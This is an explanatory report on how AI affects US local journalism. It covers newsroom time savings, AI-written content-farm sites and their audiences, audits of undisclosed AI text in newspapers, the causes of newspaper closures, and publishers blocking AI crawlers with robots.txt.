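AI can save local reporters time on following public meetings, searching records, and drafting routine items such as police logs. The Associated Press built tools for several of these tasks with five US local newsrooms and released them in 2023. One, for the public broadcaster Michigan Radio, transcribes recordings of city council meetings and alerts reporters when a chosen keyword comes up. Another writes up police reports for the Brainerd Dispatch, a Minnesota newspaper.

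Reporters can save considerable time if they stop writing their own first drafts. Chris Quinn, the editor of the Plain Dealer in Cleveland, told readers in February 2026 that some of its reporters now give their notes to an AI tool, which produces a draft for people to check. He estimated, rather than measured, that his own policy freed about one working day a week for each of them to spend on interviews and meeting sources.

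In 2014 the Associated Press began using software to write reports on company earnings by filling in templates with financial data, without generative AI. By the agency's estimate, this freed about a fifth of the time its journalists had spent on these reports, and the agency covered about ten times as many companies. In July 2015, the software reported that Netflix's share price had fallen by 71% since the start of the year. The price had actually more than doubled, but the software did not account for Netflix having just split each share into seven. A business reporter would probably have known about the split. A generative model can also invent facts that are not in its source, and only someone who checks the source will notice.

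Suppose a newsroom loses a share *L* of its reporters, and AI cuts the time each story takes by a share *t*. Its output is then (1 − *L*)/(1 − *t*) times what it was, so such savings make up for the lost income only if *t* is at least as large as *L*. If reporters are cut in proportion to income, the example print weekly needs AI to save 5% of each reporter's time, or two hours in a 40-hour week, and the web-only site needs 20%, or eight hours.

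Meeting transcripts alone might be enough for the weekly. Suppose a reporter sits through two two-hour council meetings a week. If she instead spends 45 minutes per meeting reading the relevant parts of a transcript and checking the quotations against the recording, she saves two and a half hours a week. The transcripts cost about a dollar. The web-only site would need to save over three times as many hours, about as many as Quinn reports in Cleveland.

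This assumes that all the saved time goes back into reporting. If the owner of the web-only site used half of it to cut more jobs, output would fall by 10% even with AI saving a full day a week. If the owner used all of it to cut jobs, output would fall by 20%, the same as without AI.

The calculation also treats all stories as equal, but AI helps with some more than others. A search tool could have found the fire chief's memo in a large batch of released documents, but only after the reporter had thought to request them. No tool would have persuaded the council member to explain his vote. A newsroom that relies on transcripts instead of sending reporters to council meetings may publish more stories about votes and fewer about the reasons for them.

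There is little firm evidence on whether owners have spent the savings on reporting or kept them as profit. The Associated Press said in 2014 that automation would not eliminate any jobs, and Quinn says that the Plain Dealer's reporters use the extra day for reporting, but both are employers describing their own decisions. Zhao and Berman counted job advertisements, which don't show how many journalists left or what the remaining ones did with their time. The Craigslist and French studies suggest that owners under financial pressure are more likely to take the savings as job cuts. An owner with steady income, such as a nonprofit with a multi-year grant, has more freedom to spend the saved time on reporting.

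## Cheap synthetic articles that compete for readers and advertisers

Some publishers use AI instead of hiring any reporters. In November 2026, a new website called Signal News Harrisonburg was posting AI summaries of local stories in Harrisonburg, Virginia, including one from the city's newspaper, the Daily News-Record. The site belongs to a large network that targets cities across the United States, according to *AI-powered websites summarize, repost local journalism in Harrisonburg and beyond* (Hagi, 2026).

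### From a reporter's story to an automated ad

The operator of such a site takes a story that someone else published and uses a language model to rewrite or translate it, so that the wording no longer matches the original. The operator then posts it under an invented author's name, on a site with a name like a newspaper's, and uses an automated service such as Google's AdSense to fill the page with ads.

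For *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, Waugh (2025) interviewed Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist who has tracked these sites since early 2024. Manach said that dozens of operators try to reach readers through Google's Discover feed, hoping to earn thousands of dollars a day from ads on their sites. Others sell links that push their customers' websites up the search rankings. He believes that at least two owners have become millionaires, but nobody has published their accounts.

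Synthetic articles can make money with few readers. Three automated ads at $5 per thousand impressions earn 1.5 cents per page view, so a generated article that cost 6.2 cents, including a web search and reading one page, pays for itself at the fifth view. A $389 reported story would need about 26,000 views at the same rates. If Discover sends 10,000 people to one synthetic article, the $150 it earns covers the cost of about 2,400 more, even if nobody reads them.

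Google told Waugh that its systems keep the "vast majority" of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover and keep search 99% free of spam. Even if that is true, the business can still be profitable, because an operator can afford thousands of failures for each success.

Buying a site that Google already ranks well is another way to find readers. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, which bought specialist publications and filled them with thousands of AI articles a month. The company claimed in 2025 that its network had passed 50 million page views a month. At 1.5 cents a view, that would bring in $9 million a year, enough to employ 96 reporters. Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google. The company stopped publishing in September 2026, less than two weeks after the investigation appeared, according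 to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026), by the same reporters. Its best-known publications covered subjects such as space and technology, so it competed with local papers only for advertising and for places in Google's feeds.

### How many sites there are

The most widely quoted count of AI-generated news sites comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells the data. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, lists four conditions a site must meet to be counted: AI produces a substantial part of its content, there is strong evidence that people do little checking before publication, an average reader could mistake the site for the work of journalists, and the site does not clearly disclose its use of AI. Software from Pangram Labs, which makes an AI-text detector, finds candidate sites, and analysts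 remove the false positives.

NewsGuard's list had 3,006 sites in 16 languages in March 2026, more than twice as many as a year before. The company put the growth at 300 to 500 new sites a month. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) gives a count of 3,749 by July, or about 190 new sites a month. Growth may have been slower than NewsGuard expected, or its analysts may not have kept up.

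Manach's count for the French site Next is much larger, although it covers mostly one language. He had found 70 sites early in his search, more than 4,000 by July 2025 and about 15,000 a year later. His count is probably larger mainly because it includes any news site that AI writes "in whole or in part", whether or not people check the text. Neither count measures how many businesses are involved. Jordaan reports that fewer than 300 operators run most of the French sites, or about 50 sites each.

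### AI text in established newspapers

Newspapers that employ reporters also publish synthetic text. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram's AI detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers put online between June and September 2025. The detector labelled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and another 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing, about 9.1% in all.

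The detector flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. A few big papers with many articles dominate the second figure, and the gap narrows to 8.5% against 5% if every newspaper counts equally. Weather stories had the highest share of any subject, while crime and religion were near the bottom. The share also varied by owner, from under 1% at Hearst to more than 15% at Boone Newsmedia, a chain of small papers.

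If a reporter gives her interview notes to an AI tool and checks the draft, the detector may flag the article even though its facts are new. The 9% figure therefore does not show that 9% of newspaper articles are derivative. The study's smaller accuracy check is more worrying. It found at least one invented or wrong claim in 41 of 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated, compared with five of 100 labelled human. The errors included made-up quotations and incorrect statistics. Only seven of 200 flagged articles from different newspapers disclosed the use of AI.

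These results depend on the detector, Pangram, which two of the study's authors created. Its false alarms seem too rare to matter. An independent test cited in the study found that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of human writing. The researchers also ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces that three national papers had published before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged five. At that rate, fewer than 190 of the 17,059 flagged articles in the main sample would be false alarms.

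In a sample of 1,000 articles, a second commercial detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4% of its "AI" labels. If Pangram were wrong about every disputed "AI" label, the share of newspaper articles with AI text would still be about 7%.

Detectors are more likely to mistake AI text for human writing than the reverse. In one test, a model translated 300 English articles into 12 languages, and their AI scores fell by 13% on average. An operator who wants to hide a rewritten story could probably do so by having software alter it again. The 9.1% figure may therefore be too low even for 2025, and models and newsroom habits have changed since.

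### One editor for 355 towns

Good Daily, a network of newsletters, is the best-documented case of automated local news in the United States. Its founder, Matthew Henderson, was the only editor of daily newsletters for 355 towns and cities in 47 states, including Good Day Fort Collins in Colorado and Good Day Walla Walla in Washington. Deck (2025), who broke the story for Nieman Lab, found 337 of them, including 31 in Texas. The newsletters looked local, but Henderson ran them from New York City, and all of them carried the same seven reader testimonials, according to KUNC (2025), a Colorado public radio station.

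Henderson's software collected local reporters' stories from other outlets in each town and turned them into a short round-up, according to *Bots scrub local news created by other journalists* (2025). Limestone Post reports that he defends this by saying he uses AI to send readers to stories written by people, some of which require a subscription.

He has a point if readers click the links. A headline with a link can bring a newspaper more visitors than it takes away, as the closure of Google News in Spain showed. But a newsletter that tells subscribers how the council voted and why gives them less reason to open the paper, and there are no figures on how many of Good Daily's readers clicked through.

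6AM City, which publishes local newsletters, bought Good Daily and hired Henderson to run its engineering, so the network now has more money behind it. Simon Owens, who writes a newsletter about the media business, reports that 6AM City now starts AI-written newsletters in towns of as few as 20,000 people for pennies a day, without hiring an editor at first. The company operates in over 400 markets and has more than two million subscribers.

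These services often arrive in places that already have reporters. Lexington, Massachusetts, lost its old newspaper, the Minuteman, and a newer outlet, the Lexington Observer, now covers the town. Kennedy (2026) writes that Observer reporter Maggie Scales counted four AI news networks there, including Nanopress, which sends morning newsletters to more than 70 communities around Boston and draws on local government, civic groups and news organizations.

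Some of the newer services collect facts themselves. Hutchins (2026), in *AI ‘newsroom’ coming to your town in Colorado?*, describes a franchise called Daily News, from the founder of Ancestry.com. Its software covers a town's public meetings every day, while a local editor finds readers and sells sponsorships at first, and later ads and subscriptions. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* calls these operations one-person newsrooms, with software doing the writing, publishing and marketing. In the town of Ouray, a prospective editor could claim the local edition for $299 a month, or $3,588 a year, which is about 4% of what a reporter costs.

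A service like this could be useful in a town where no reporter attends council meetings, because residents could learn how the council voted. In Ouray, it would sell ads to the same shops as the Ouray County Plaindealer. The newspaper would then have less money to find information that isn't in a meeting transcript, such as an internal memo.

### How many readers they win

Most AI-written sites have hardly any readers, so the number of sites is a poor measure of competition. The best audience figures come from Médiamétrie, the company that measures French media audiences, which tracks the devices of 20,000 people. Krug and Manach (2025), in *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, used this panel to follow 251 of the 8,900 AI-written sites that Next had identified by then. They chose the sites that had appeared among the 1,000 that Discover recommended most, about 3% of the total. Panel members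 had visited 186 of them.

In October 2025, 15.7 million people, a quarter of the French population, visited at least one of the sites. Together, the sites would have ranked eighth among French news sites, but visitors did not stay long.

| France, October 2025 | News sites | AI-written sites |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors a day | 17.3 million | 1.7 million |
| Pages viewed a day | 170.8 million | 4.4 million |
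| Time per visitor a day | 11 min 14 s | 1 min 15 s |
| Time per page | 68 s | 25 s |

The AI-written sites had 2.5% as many page views as the news sites and about 1.1% as much reading time, calculated by multiplying visitors by time spent. Even in this successful group of AI-written sites, 87% had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month.

The audience has grown since. By April 2026 the monthly audience had reached 23 million, nearly 40% of the population, according to GESTE's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a press release from the French online publishers' association and its research partners. Part of the increase may come from the list of sites counted, which now includes sites that Microsoft's MSN portal recommends. The release also reports 3.5 million visitors, which appears to be the daily audience and would be double October's. If each visitor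 still viewed two and a half pages, the AI-generated sites would have about 5% as many page views as the news sites had in October.

If the same were true in the United States and every one of those views replaced a view of a real news site, the example print weekly, with $91,250 a year in web advertising, would lose roughly $4,500. That is a quarter of what it loses from falling search traffic in the same example, and about a twentieth of the cost of a reporter. The true loss is probably smaller, because people don't visit AI-written sites instead of news sites. In the French panel, 84% of those who visited an AI-written site on a given day also visited a news site that day, compared with 36% of internet users in general.

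But this estimate may miss the damage from lost places in Google's Discover feed and from lower ad prices. Over 60% of the French sites' traffic came from Google, and a rewritten story in Discover takes a place the original could have had. That matters to publishers who have lost search visits and now rely on the feed. AI-written pages also add to the number of ad slots for sale, which should lower ad prices, although nobody seems to have measured by how much. The French panel doesn't capture the local newsletters because they reach people by email, and their finances are private. Patch, a chain of local news sites that also sends out AI newsletters, did not tell the Columbia Journalism Review how much the newsletters earn.

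### False stories

Some synthetic articles are false. Waugh lists stories that Discover recommended to French readers, including reports that France would abolish banknotes in October 2025 and that the government would take money from savings accounts to pay for the war in Ukraine. Frightening headlines attract clicks, so an operator has little reason to check them. Journalists at other outlets repeated one false claim, that cars more than ten years old would soon need a yearly inspection.

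The motive can also be political. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) found sites of unknown origin that posed as local news in districts with close US House races. ChatGPT used them in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet work out how much false content to expect in the second version of their model. A share *ω* (omega) of readers can recognise falsehoods and ignore them. The others can't, and divide their attention over everything that outlets publish. A falsehood costs a fraction *θ* (theta) of what a true story costs. Outlets add falsehoods as long as these earn more for each dollar spent than true stories do. As falsehoods multiply, true stories become scarcer, and the discerning readers' attention is concentrated on fewer of them, so each one earns more. The two kinds end up equally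 profitable when the false share of new content is

*P* = 1 − [(*ω*/(1 − *ω*)) × (*θ*/(1 − *θ*))]^(1/(1−*σ*))

where *σ* is, as before, the rate at which people's reading time grows with the amount of news. The formula assumes that both kinds of reader value news equally. It applies when the expression in square brackets is below 1, which is the same as saying that *ω* and *θ* add up to less than 1. Otherwise nobody publishes falsehoods. If 60% of readers can tell, for example, lying pays only when it costs less than 40% as much as reporting.

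The table uses *ω* = 0.6 and the values from the paper's graphs, including *σ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.2. The third column compares the flow of true news with what outlets would produce from the same stock if nobody published falsehoods.

| Cost of a falsehood, *θ* | False share, *P* | Flow of true news | Stable stock of true news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | 0 | 100% | 6.2 |
| 0.3 | 59% | 72% | 4.7 |
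| 0.2 | 86% | 50% | none |
| 0.1 | 97% | 31% | none |

With these values, the stock of true news collapses once a falsehood costs less than about 26% as much as a true story, even if AI takes no more visits than before. A larger share of discerning readers would prevent this. At *θ* = 0.3, raising that share from 60% to 70% removes false content completely. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are confident that AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce relative to true stories. They are less sure how it affects *ω*, since it can help people check claims as well as disguise false ones, but they expect the disguising effect to be stronger for now.

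With actual costs, the model predicts far too much false news. A generated article costs 6.2 cents and a reported one $389, a ratio of about one to six thousand, and at that value of *θ* practically everything new would be false. The model's weak point is its assumption that readers who can't tell the two kinds apart divide their attention according to how much of each exists. In France, even the AI-written sites that had done well on Discover together got only about 1% as much reading time as the news sites. Search engines filter out some AI-written sites, and many people go straight to outlets they know. The model better describes a feed that ranks stories only by the clicks they get.

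### Accurate articles that add nothing

An accurate rewrite of the fire station story doesn't mislead anyone about the fire station. It does harm only if it takes a reader or an advertiser from the paper that reported the story. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model leaves out this harm because it assumes that each outlet produces information no other outlet has, so every article in the model is either false or both new and true.

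*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models creative platforms where AI content costs nothing to make and readers like it as much as human work but have limited time. The income from each item on a subject is proportional to (*p*/*q*)^*α*, where *p* is the number of interested readers, *q* is the number of items and *α* lies between 0 and 1. With *α* at 0.5, doubling the number of items cuts the income from each by 29%. A council story that cost $389 to produce and used to earn $500 would then earn $354, so the newspaper would stop covering the council even if every competing article were accurate.

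This probably exaggerates the effect on news in one respect, because every item in the model has the same chance of pleasing a reader, whereas French readers in 2013 preferred original stories to copies when they could see both. It probably understates the effect in another, because people in the model read 41% more when the number of items doubles, and four articles about the same council vote are unlikely to increase reading that much. If total reading didn't grow at all, doubling the number of items would halve the income from each.

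Accurate copies seem to be a larger problem for local papers than false stories. The false stories that did well on Discover were mostly about national subjects that frighten people everywhere, such as savings and pensions, while the Lexington and Harrisonburg sites reuse ordinary local information. A model can also introduce an error when it rewrites a true story, and the copy then both competes with the original and misinforms its readers.

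### Whether fakes send readers back to newspapers

Fakes could also help newspapers, if worried readers turn to a source they know. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a field experiment that Campante, Durante, Hagemeister and Sen (2025) ran with a German newspaper. It found that greater concern about AI-generated misinformation lowered people's trust in news content in general but increased demand for the most trusted outlets. Both can happen because a reader who trusts all news less can still find a reliable newspaper more useful when the alternatives get worse. The Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model leaves out reputation, so outlets in it don't get this benefit.

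A small local paper would gain only if readers knew it and could tell it apart from its imitators. An established weekly whose editor is well known in town might gain. A start-up like the Lexington Observer has a harder task, because its name is no more familiar to newcomers than that of the Lexington-Concord Courier, one of the four AI networks in the town. Papers that publish unlabelled AI text with invented quotations risk losing this advantage, and the US audit found AI text most often in smaller papers.

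The gain would also have to be fairly large. The example weekly would need about 415 more subscribers at $44 a year, an increase of 14%, to replace the $18,250 it loses from search. A web-only site has no print subscribers to build on, so it would have to find subscribers among visitors who mostly arrive through a search engine or a feed, where the imitators appear beside it.

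## Why local papers are closing, and how much of it is due to AI

Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 newspapers closed in the United States, nearly three a week. AI answers and synthetic articles spread quickly over the same months, but newspapers had already been closing at roughly this rate for twenty years. Most of those closing now are small papers that probably never earned much from search visits.

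### What counts as a newspaper or a news desert

The figures come from researchers at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism, who track local outlets county by county. According to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Methodology*, they compiled the 2025 edition of their annual report by checking the membership lists of state press associations against industry databases. Where possible, they then read several editions of each paper to see whether it covered public meetings, such as school board meetings. They left out advertising sheets, business journals, lifestyle magazines and anything published monthly or every two weeks.

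Websites have to pass a similar test, and the researchers exclude news aggregators and AI-generated content farms. Patch, a chain of local news sites, had more than 11,000 sites in 2025. Software checked the ten latest stories on each and counted the site only if at least two were original and published within the past month. *The State of Local News 2025* (Metzger, 2025) reports that 535 Patch sites offered original local reporting and that almost all the others were collections of aggregated newsletters. A town whose only news service is an AI summary of other people's stories therefore counts as having no local news source in Medill's data.

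In Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), project director Zach Metzger describes a news desert as a county without any source of "professional, locally based news". The 2026 report included commercial television newsrooms for the first time. Adding a type of outlet can only lower the number of deserts, so this can't explain why the number rose.

Medill's method counts outlets, not how much reporting they do. A daily that cuts its newsroom from ten reporters to one still counts as one newspaper. If the fire station town lost its only paper while another town in the county kept one, Medill would record a closure but no new desert. Rebuild Local News' *The Crisis* counts journalists instead, and finds that more than 209 million people live in communities where essential local reporting has nearly disappeared. About 47 million live in counties with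 one local source or none, according to *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合* (久遠, 2026), a Japanese media trade site's article on Medill's 2026 report. Rebuild Local News is a campaign group with an interest in a broad definition, but its measure would register a layoff that Medill's misses.

The database also has no figures on small papers' online readers and doesn't list reasons for closures, so on its own it can't show how many closures AI caused.

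### Twenty years of decline

| | 2005 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 8,891 | 5,419 | about 5,400 |
| Counties with no local source | just over 150 | 212 | 238 |
| Counties with one local source | – | 1,525 | about 1,500 |
| Closures in the latest 14 months | – | 136 | 170 |

The total number of newspapers seems hardly to have changed in the last year, although 170 closed. Medill probably added papers that were new or that it had missed before, so the closures are a better guide to the year than the totals. It is slightly unclear whether the 170 includes mergers, as the Japanese article says it does. If it does, the increase over the year before is 15%, because Metzger counts 148 papers lost in the 2025 period with mergers included. If it doesn't, the increase is 25%.

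The Local News Initiative writes that a stream of closures has "morphed into a raging river", which is fair compared with the previous two years but not with the previous twenty. The country lost close to 3,500 newspapers between 2005 and 2025, an average of about 175 a year. The latest 170 closures took place over 14 months, a rate of about 146 a year. Because fewer papers are left, though, the share closing each year has risen slightly, from an average of about 2.4% to 2.7%.

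Jobs followed a similar pattern. Newspapers lost more than 270,000 jobs over those two decades, according to Poynter (2025), and Metzger puts the loss at more than three-quarters of the total. Losing three-quarters of jobs over twenty years works out to an average decline of 6.7% a year. In the year before the 2025 report, roughly the first full year of AI Overviews in the United States, newspaper jobs fell by 7%. These figures cover all newspaper jobs, including printers and advertising staff.

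According to Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026), the number of news deserts rose by 26 in one year, compared with six the year before. This was the largest annual rise in at least five years and makes up about 30% of the increase since 2005. However, a county becomes a news desert only when it loses its last outlet. Two decades of closures had left nearly half of all counties with a single source, usually a weekly, so each closure is now more likely to create a desert than it was in 2005.

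AI's influence should be easiest to see in web traffic. Metzger reports that monthly page views at 100 of the largest papers fell by more than 40% on average in four years, and Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) puts the latest fall for local newspapers' websites at 50%. But most of the four years to 2025 came before Google turned on AI Overviews by default. Facebook also gave news less prominence in its feed around 2022, so papers lost visits that didn't come from search.

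About nine-tenths of the newspapers that have disappeared since 2005 did so before AI Overviews existed. The rest might have closed for new reasons, so it matters what else was happening to them.

### The older causes and when they took effect

Newspapers' decline started with print advertising, which had supported them for a century and began to collapse in the few years after 2005. Craigslist had already taken many of the classifieds. Print circulation has since fallen by about 80 million copies, or 70%. Falling print advertising is still the main reason newspaper revenue is expected to drop 5% this year.

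Chains and investment firms bought many of the weakened papers, and a decade ago their mass closures and mergers created most of the new deserts. In Metzger's 2025 count, by contrast, only a tenth of the papers that disappeared had belonged to one of the ten largest companies. Half of the 136 closures were at independent companies that owned five papers or fewer, and only eight were at papers owned by investment firms, according to Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025). This doesn't necessarily mean that investment firms now treat their papers better, because merging papers and cutting staff can reduce costs for years without a closure.

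The reasons small owners give for closing predate generative AI. Four Minnesota papers closed in May 2025 because their combined revenue no longer covered their expenses. The Wasatch Wave, in Utah, closed after 136 years when its owners retired. The Aurelia Star, in Iowa, closed after the county board of supervisors voted to stop placing public notices in it. Governments must publish these notices by law, and they are an important source of income for small papers. Metzger writes in *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* (ReportEarth) that the economic uncertainty of 2025 was hard on small independent papers, as it was on other small businesses.

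Lack of a successor is a problem for some papers, but many could still find a buyer. Almost 250 newspapers changed hands in more than 100 deals in the year before the 2025 report.

The newest cost pressure is newsprint, whose price has risen 18%, about five times the general rate of inflation. American mills had closed or switched to other products, and by April 2026 only one US producer was left. Unlike websites, weeklies sold mainly on paper can't avoid this cost.

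Congress also withdrew more than $1 billion from public broadcasting in July 2025, which ended federal funding for local NPR and PBS stations. The 342 public stations in Medill's count reach 82% of news deserts, so the cut threatens local news in places that have already lost their papers. The cut probably explains only a few of the new deserts, because public radio was the sole local source in nine counties.

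### Thirty closures in Illinois

Illinois lost 30 papers between July 2025 and August 2026, about 18% of the national total and twice as many as Iowa, which lost the second most. All were small or medium-sized. The closures left a stretch of about 130 miles across five southern counties with essentially no local journalism.

In June 2026 Paddock Publications closed more than a dozen papers, including Monday's Pub in the town of Anna. Those closures equal more than a third of the national increase from 136 to 170. Because one owner can change the national figure this much, a one-year rise is weak evidence of any general cause, including AI.

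The Local News Initiative blames the year's closures on rising costs and shrinking revenue, which were hardest on independent owners with slim profits. It says revenue fell because print advertising slumped and digital income grew more slowly. Of these, AI could most plausibly have affected digital income, by reducing visits to papers' websites.

Some of the state's losses don't appear as closures. The Southern Illinoisan, a regional paper in Marion, has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. *Bloomington-Normal not immune from journalism and media cuts* (Stock and Denham, 2026) reports that in Bloomington, the Pantagraph let its top editor go in what looked like a cost-cutting move, and the radio company Cumulus Media gutted its local news department. Medill still counts the Pantagraph and the Southern Illinoisan as newspapers.

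A nonprofit called Southern Illinois Source started in October to cover the area's news deserts, with a $100,000 grant and help from journalism students. At the earlier estimate of $93,300 per reporter, the grant would pay for about one full-time reporter for a year.

### Small papers close while large sites lose visits

The argument that AI adds little to closures is that the papers closing are mostly small weeklies that depend on print, while AI answers hurt websites. News deserts also tend to be rural and poor, and on average fewer than half of their residents can get the fastest fixed internet connections. People with slow connections can still search Google, but the slow connections suggest that the papers there didn't depend on web traffic.

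McClatchy executives told staff in November 2026 that the chain's unique visitors had fallen by 39% in a year (Keierleber, 2026, *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*). The chain laid off more than 90 journalists that September, but it still runs 29 dailies in 14 states. A person close to the decision told the New York Times that the layoffs were not about AI. The size of the fall in visitors partly supports this. Search supplied about 30% of visits to the largest US news sites, so if McClatchy's sites are similar, losing all search traffic would not fully explain a 39% fall.

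AI could speed up closures because a small further loss of income may be enough to close a paper that is already struggling. The example print weekly from earlier shows how large that loss might be. It earns $365,950 a year, and a 5% fall, in line with the industry forecast, would cost it $18,300 in the first year. Based on the earlier estimate of the search visits that AI Overviews remove, its annual income is about $4,900 lower than it would otherwise be. Spread over the 27 months from May 2024 to August 2026, that is about $2,200 of each year's decline, or an eighth. Adding the earlier, generous allowance for chatbots raises AI's share to a little over a fifth.

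If the weekly started with a profit of 10% of its income, or $36,600, and its income kept falling by $18,300 a year while its costs stayed the same, the profit would last 24 months. It would last about 27 months without AI Overviews, and about 31 without AI Overviews or chatbots. AI would therefore bring the closure forward by three to seven months. If newsprint costs a tenth of the paper's income, a single 18% rise in its price would bring the closure forward by about four months.

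These figures are illustrative, and many weeklies have less web traffic than the one in the example. Still, they show how AI could speed up closures without being the main cause of any of them. If AI brought every closure forward by three months, one year's count could include fifteen months of closures, a temporary 25% rise.

The number of closures also understates what AI might do to reporting. If the average closed paper employed two journalists, McClatchy's layoffs removed as many journalists as 45 closures would have. Lost visits should therefore reduce newsroom jobs first at large papers that stay open, and closure data miss those cuts. The Craigslist study similarly found that Craigslist reduced the number of newspaper jobs but not the number of newspapers.

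### Slower ways AI could matter

AI could also contribute to closures by making it harder for print papers to move online. Fewer than a fifth of US dailies still print and deliver seven days a week, so most publishers need digital income to replace lost print income. McClatchy's paid digital subscribers fell by 17% in a year, according to Keierleber, and at that rate it would lose half of them in less than four years. Its managers told staff that local journalism was no longer a viable business model. They plan to have AI agents take over repeated tasks and to open four websites on subjects such as college sport and true crime. The chief operating officer said one purpose was to "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat".

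AI may not have caused that subscriber loss. Readers may have left because the papers had fewer reporters after years of cuts under Chatham Asset Management, the hedge fund that bought the chain in 2020. But losing first-time visitors from search would also reduce new subscriptions.

A small paper's sale price depends on what the buyer expects to earn, so if buyers expect less digital income, more retiring owners could also be unable to sell. The 2025 figures include almost 250 sales, which don't suggest that buyers had become scarce by then, though some may have wanted papers to merge or cut.

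AI has not visibly discouraged people from starting local news outlets, although start-ups look the most exposed to lost website visits. Medill found 75 new outlets in the latest year, compared with an average of about 60 a year over the past five years. AI may still reduce how many survive, and the new outlets rarely open where papers have closed. In 2025, more than 90% of digital-only local sites were in metropolitan counties, while almost 80% of news deserts were mostly rural.

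### How a study could separate AI from the rest

Researchers could compare the share of each paper's visits that came from Google in 2023, before AI Overviews, with the share of its reporters it lost by the end of 2026. Suppose papers that got 60% of their visits from search lost 20% of their reporters, and papers that got 10% from search lost 12%. The loss would rise by 1.6 percentage points for every ten points of dependence on search. A paper with no search visits would lose 10.4% of its reporters, and one that got a third of its visits from search would lose 15.7%. About a third of the second paper's loss would come from its dependence on search.

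This comparison works only if the two groups were following the same trend before May 2024. The researchers would need to check that papers dependent on search weren't already cutting faster, and to compare papers with similar sizes, owners and local economies. Even then, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of anything else that reduced search visits, such as a change in how Google ranks pages.

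Researchers could also score each paper by how often AI Overviews appear for the subjects it covers, since some subjects trigger them far more often than others. A paper that attracts searchers with gardening advice and school guides might lose more visits than one that gets the same share of its visits from searches for its own name. If papers with higher scores cut more jobs than lower-scoring papers that rely equally on search, AI would be the likelier explanation.

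AI's effect on closures is hard to measure, mainly because there is no widely used and easily accessible record of online readership for thousands of small papers. Closures are also rare, which would make any estimate imprecise. Suppose researchers had readership figures for all 5,400 papers and split the papers into two halves by how much they depend on search. About 5.3% of papers close in two years at the current rate, and chance alone could make the halves differ by about 1.2 percentage points. AI would have to raise closures in the more search-dependent half by more than a fifth before the study could reliably detect it. Reporter numbers change at many more papers, so a study of those could detect a smaller effect.

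None of the studies described so far follows local newspapers all the way from lost visits to lost reporters or closure.

Because AI Overviews reached countries at different times, comparing countries could help isolate the feature's effect, as it did in the Wikipedia study. American local papers could be compared with German ones in the months before AI Overviews reached the European Union. The German papers were also unaffected by the US cuts to public broadcasting. Canada would be a harder comparison because Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023, so Canadian papers had already lost visits before AI Overviews arrived.

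## Blocking AI crawlers and selling licences

A newspaper that loses visits to AI answers can block AI companies from fetching its pages, or charge them for access, without waiting for a court or legislature to act. Charging usually depends on being able to block, since few companies will pay for pages they can get for free.

### How a publisher refuses a crawler

Most crawlers read a small text file called robots.txt before they take anything else from a website. The publisher uses this file to list crawlers by name and the parts of the site each one should leave alone. Two lines are enough to turn away GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect text for training its models:

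```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. Writing `/council/` instead would close only the folder of council stories.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Public Knowledge reports that some AI firms ignore the file, and that others may disguise their crawlers or copy pages from the Internet Archive. It cites data from TollBit, a company that charges AI firms for access to publishers' sites. In that data, sites that used robots.txt to turn away AI answer crawlers received as many visitors from AI apps as before, which suggests that the crawlers kept coming. TollBit benefits from this finding because it sells an alternative to robots.txt.

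A publisher can also have its server refuse requests from AI crawlers. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, began blocking these crawlers by default in mid-2025. Blocking works against crawlers that identify themselves, but disguised ones are harder to catch.

What a publisher gives up by refusing depends on what the crawler is for.

| Purpose of the crawling | How to refuse | What the publisher gives up |
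|---|---|---|
| Training AI models | Name GPTBot (OpenAI) or Google-Extended (Google) in robots.txt | Possible mentions by future models |
| Writing AI answers from current pages | Name OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI) in robots.txt, or change a setting in Google's Search Console | Links and visits from those answers |
| Ordinary search | Name Googlebot in robots.txt | Visits from Google Search |

AI crawling to answer users' questions now matters more to a news site than crawling to train models. In early 2025 it overtook training crawling on TollBit's network for the first time.

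### What Google lets publishers refuse

For two years after AI Overviews arrived, publishers could not opt out of them without also damaging their place in ordinary search, because Google used the same crawler for both. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers* that Google executive Sulina Connal told publishers in February 2026 that separating the two was a "huge engineering project". Four months later, under pressure from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Google began testing a separate control on British sites, as it announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* that the worldwide rollout was under way by the end of August.

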